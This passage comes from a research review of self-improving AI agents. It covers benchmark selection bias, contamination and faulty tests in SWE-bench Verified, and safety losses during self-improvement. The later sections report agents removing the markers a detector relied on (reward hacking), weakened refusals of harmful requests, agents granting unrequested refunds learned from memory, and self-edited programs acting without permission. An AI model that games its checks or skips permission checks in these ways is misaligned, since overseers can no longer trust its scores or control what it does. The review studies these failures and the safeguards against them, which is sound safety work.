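
The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about

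50% + 2.43 · 6.5% ≈ 66%.

The best of the 80 would fall back to 50% on new tasks, although it had not changed. Longer tests reduce the error but don't remove it. The top score would still be about 59% on 200 tasks and 55% on 500.

These figures are somewhat high for a real benchmark, where some tasks are easy for every agent and others are impossible. If all the agents always solve 20 of the 60 tasks, never solve another 20, and have an even chance on each of the rest, the best one scores about 59% instead of 66%. In a real search the agents also differ in ability, which accounts for part of the winner's lead. The bias still appears in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

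### How far to trust SWE-bench Verified

Testing the winner again on new tasks removes this bias, but only if the tasks are sound. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first is faulty tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions over a detail that the task never specified, such as the name of a new function. Others tested for features that the task description did not mention. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the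 total, so an agent that has never seen the answers may struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The other reason is contamination: models have seen tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. These results show that the models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds to their scores.

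Contamination distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best agents both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any answers the model had memorized were available to both. A better scaffold might make those answers easier to retrieve, but that is unlikely to explain most of a 30-point gain. A newer model, however, may beat an older one because its training data contained more of the answers.

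OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The MASS experiments of October 2026 still used the older benchmark as one test among several, which is reasonable for checking whether training has damaged a model's coding.

### The same budget spent another way

Even a gain that carries over to new tasks may not justify the resources used to achieve it. Chen and colleagues found that of the 90 studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement, only 33 compared it with an alternative on the same budget.

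"The same budget" can cover only the use of the finished agent, only the search, or everything, including failed attempts and human work. Chi and colleagues, for example, compared the agents' code with the original on the same computing budget, but did not count the hours each agent spent looking for improvements.

The search cost matters less the more people use the resulting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost $22,000. At about $350 for 60 tasks, that money would have paid for roughly 3,800 more attempts by the original agent. Someone with 1,000 bugs to fix could have used it for almost four extra attempts at each, but with 100,000 bugs it would have covered an extra attempt at only one in 26, so improving the agent would be a better use of the money. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the successful one.

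Few studies make this comparison directly. In studies of memory, storing successes helped about as much as allowing two or three attempts per task, and a plain agent with more steps beat ReasoningBank on web tasks, but neither experiment involved an agent that rewrites its own code. Chen and colleagues list two self-improving systems whose developers gave a rival search program the same computation or number of tokens. Both systems beat the rival program, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would beat repeated attempts.

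In a related experiment, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compared revising an answer with starting again. It gave a simple coding agent up to four rounds on each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. In some runs the agent started afresh every round. In others it saw its previous patch, with or without a list of the tests that still failed. The paper found no detectable difference, but the experiment had only about an 11% chance of detecting one, so the result is weak evidence about whether feedback helps.

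The choice of model made a much clearer difference. With the same scaffold, the agent fully solved 29% to 38% of the tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the feedback, and 71% to 75% using the stronger Claude Sonnet. Likewise, the Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent, which used a newer model, scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, though the two were tested on different tasks and contamination may account for part of the lead.

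Spending more on the search does not reliably help. In *RSIGym* (2026), six AI research agents each had $500 per benchmark to improve an agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They succeeded in 29 of 30 cases. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, although it spent less than Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers doubled the budget for two of the research agents on two benchmarks, three of the four results improved, but two of the gains were under three percentage points and could be chance.

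### Why revision may level off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also offer a general argument about when self-improvement must slow down. Suppose quality starts at V₀, each round of revision adds a gain η, and B is the highest quality that any change within the agent's reach can produce. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If quality starts at 0.4 and the limit is 0.9, the gains cannot total more than 0.5, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The only way to avoid this is to keep raising the limit.

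The researchers suggest that an agent might improve without any change to its weights. For example, it could write a tool that runs tests in isolation and keep the tool for later rounds, which would let it find fixes it previously couldn't check. They assume that the frozen model still limits how far the agent can improve, but the agent could improve a great deal before reaching that limit. This matters for safety because developers mostly reassess a system after new training, so an agent that rewrote its tools between assessments could gain abilities that nobody had tested.

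The inequality is true, but it can't be used to predict when the gains will shrink. If the limit is far away, progress could stay fast for a long time. A benchmark alone can't test the idea either, because gains in score must shrink near 100% even if the agent's reach keeps growing. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) similarly argues that rewriting itself cannot let a program solve problems that no program with the same resources could solve, but that this more abstract limit puts no ceiling on practical improvement.

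The evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't confirm it. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, the average gain per round of revision with Claude Sonnet fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9. However, the agent stopped working on each task once it had solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also usually fell from one saved change to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern, so the decline may be typical of editing in general.

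Some evidence suggests that a new scaffold can help an agent succeed where its old one would have failed. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better algorithms and can reorganize its own search. In seven of its runs, the agent made no progress until it changed its setup. But it typically made its first change after only four attempts, so the original setup might have succeeded with more time.

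Adding more agents is a weaker remedy. On any single task, choosing the best of several agents' answers can't beat what the best agent could have done alone, though it may reach that result sooner. Across many tasks, the group can still outperform any single agent, because different agents may be best at different tasks. A majority vote works only if the agents fail on different tasks, and in this experiment most of the 30 runs failed on the same 23 of the 55 tasks.

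Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could settle whether the scaffold's reach matters. Researchers would freeze one model and give it four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every round would run to the end, even after a success. If reach does matter, pass@k at large k should level off at a higher value when a scaffold adds reach, and only the fourth scaffold should be able to raise that level during a run. If all four level off at the same value, rewriting the scaffold does not extend what the model can do on those tasks.

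### Safety losses that the score leaves out

A search can raise an agent's score by damaging the measurement. For example, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers that a detector relied on. AIDE²'s later agents, however, did less reward hacking than its first. A search can also make an agent less safe without affecting its score. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this loss of safety in agents that had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

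Two of their experiments tested agents on the same 160 harmful coding requests before and after self-improvement. One agent had stored lessons from ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the other had searched for a better workflow for short programming problems. The last column gives the results after the researchers added a simple instruction, either to treat memories only as references or to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

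| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Neither kind of practice involved harmful requests. The new workflow also looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. The cause is less clear for the memory agent. A control with equally long but irrelevant notes would help show whether the lessons themselves weakened its refusals.

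Training had a similar effect. All four Absolute Zero models tested became less safe, even though the model-written training problems contained nothing openly harmful. Earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety, so the cause may be training in general rather than self-improvement. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This gain of 13 answers in 400 could be chance.

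An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. If a customer-service agent's records show that refunds earn high ratings, it may start offering refunds that nobody requested. In 40 such invented cases, several leading models acted against the interests of the customer or the company more than 60% of the time, and never did so without the records. The researchers wrote misleading patterns into the records, so these results don't show how often such patterns arise. But in a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a similar pattern developed on its own. The agent behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating, then became much less safe.

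The tool experiments show a risk, but they don't show that agents became less safe, because they don't compare an agent with its earlier self. Agents made a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar but more sensitive one. Across eight models, they handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. When offered outside software with hidden malicious code, the best model refused it in only 7% of cases. A prompt to check for safety beforehand raised this rate to 69%, so much of the problem was that the agents had not checked.

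### Why a known failure can stay in use

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that must check permission before they act. They started with correct programs and had a language model repeatedly edit each one to cut its running costs. One way to save money is to reuse the result of an earlier permission check instead of repeating it. The cheaper programs passed every test until the researchers introduced a new way for permission to be withdrawn. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then acted without permission, while the original programs still worked correctly.

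In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for managing the archive and choosing parents. When the system used old test scores to choose which program to run, 22 of 48 histories ended with an unsafe program running, although every one of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had earned their high scores before the rules changed, and the scores had not been updated. After the researchers refreshed the scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the updated tests. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

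A second experiment, with 72 histories, separated the program the model edits from the program that runs. The table shows how many histories ended with an unsafe program in use.

| What the system rechecks under the new rules | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on the separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program it edits | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program it runs | 0 | 2 |
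| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking what runs therefore matters most, but the system also needs a rule for when every proposed replacement fails. Many searches then keep the current version, which is sensible if that version works but leaves a known failure in use if it has failed too. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose repairs for 42 unsafe programs. In 14 of the 84 cases, every proposal failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe.

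The success of a repair also depends on which program the model starts from. After three other models spent six rounds editing unsafe programs directly, 14 of 42 remained unsafe, compared with only one when they edited the original correct program. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder, which had the weakest results. Stronger models could usually repair the unsafe version too.

These safeguards did not cancel the benefits of self-improvement. With either full testing or a return to the latest version that still passed, all the final programs in the main study were correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly. The method also depends on people noticing that the rules have changed and writing tests for the new ones. If no earlier version passes those tests, the only safe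 option is to pause the agent until a version does.
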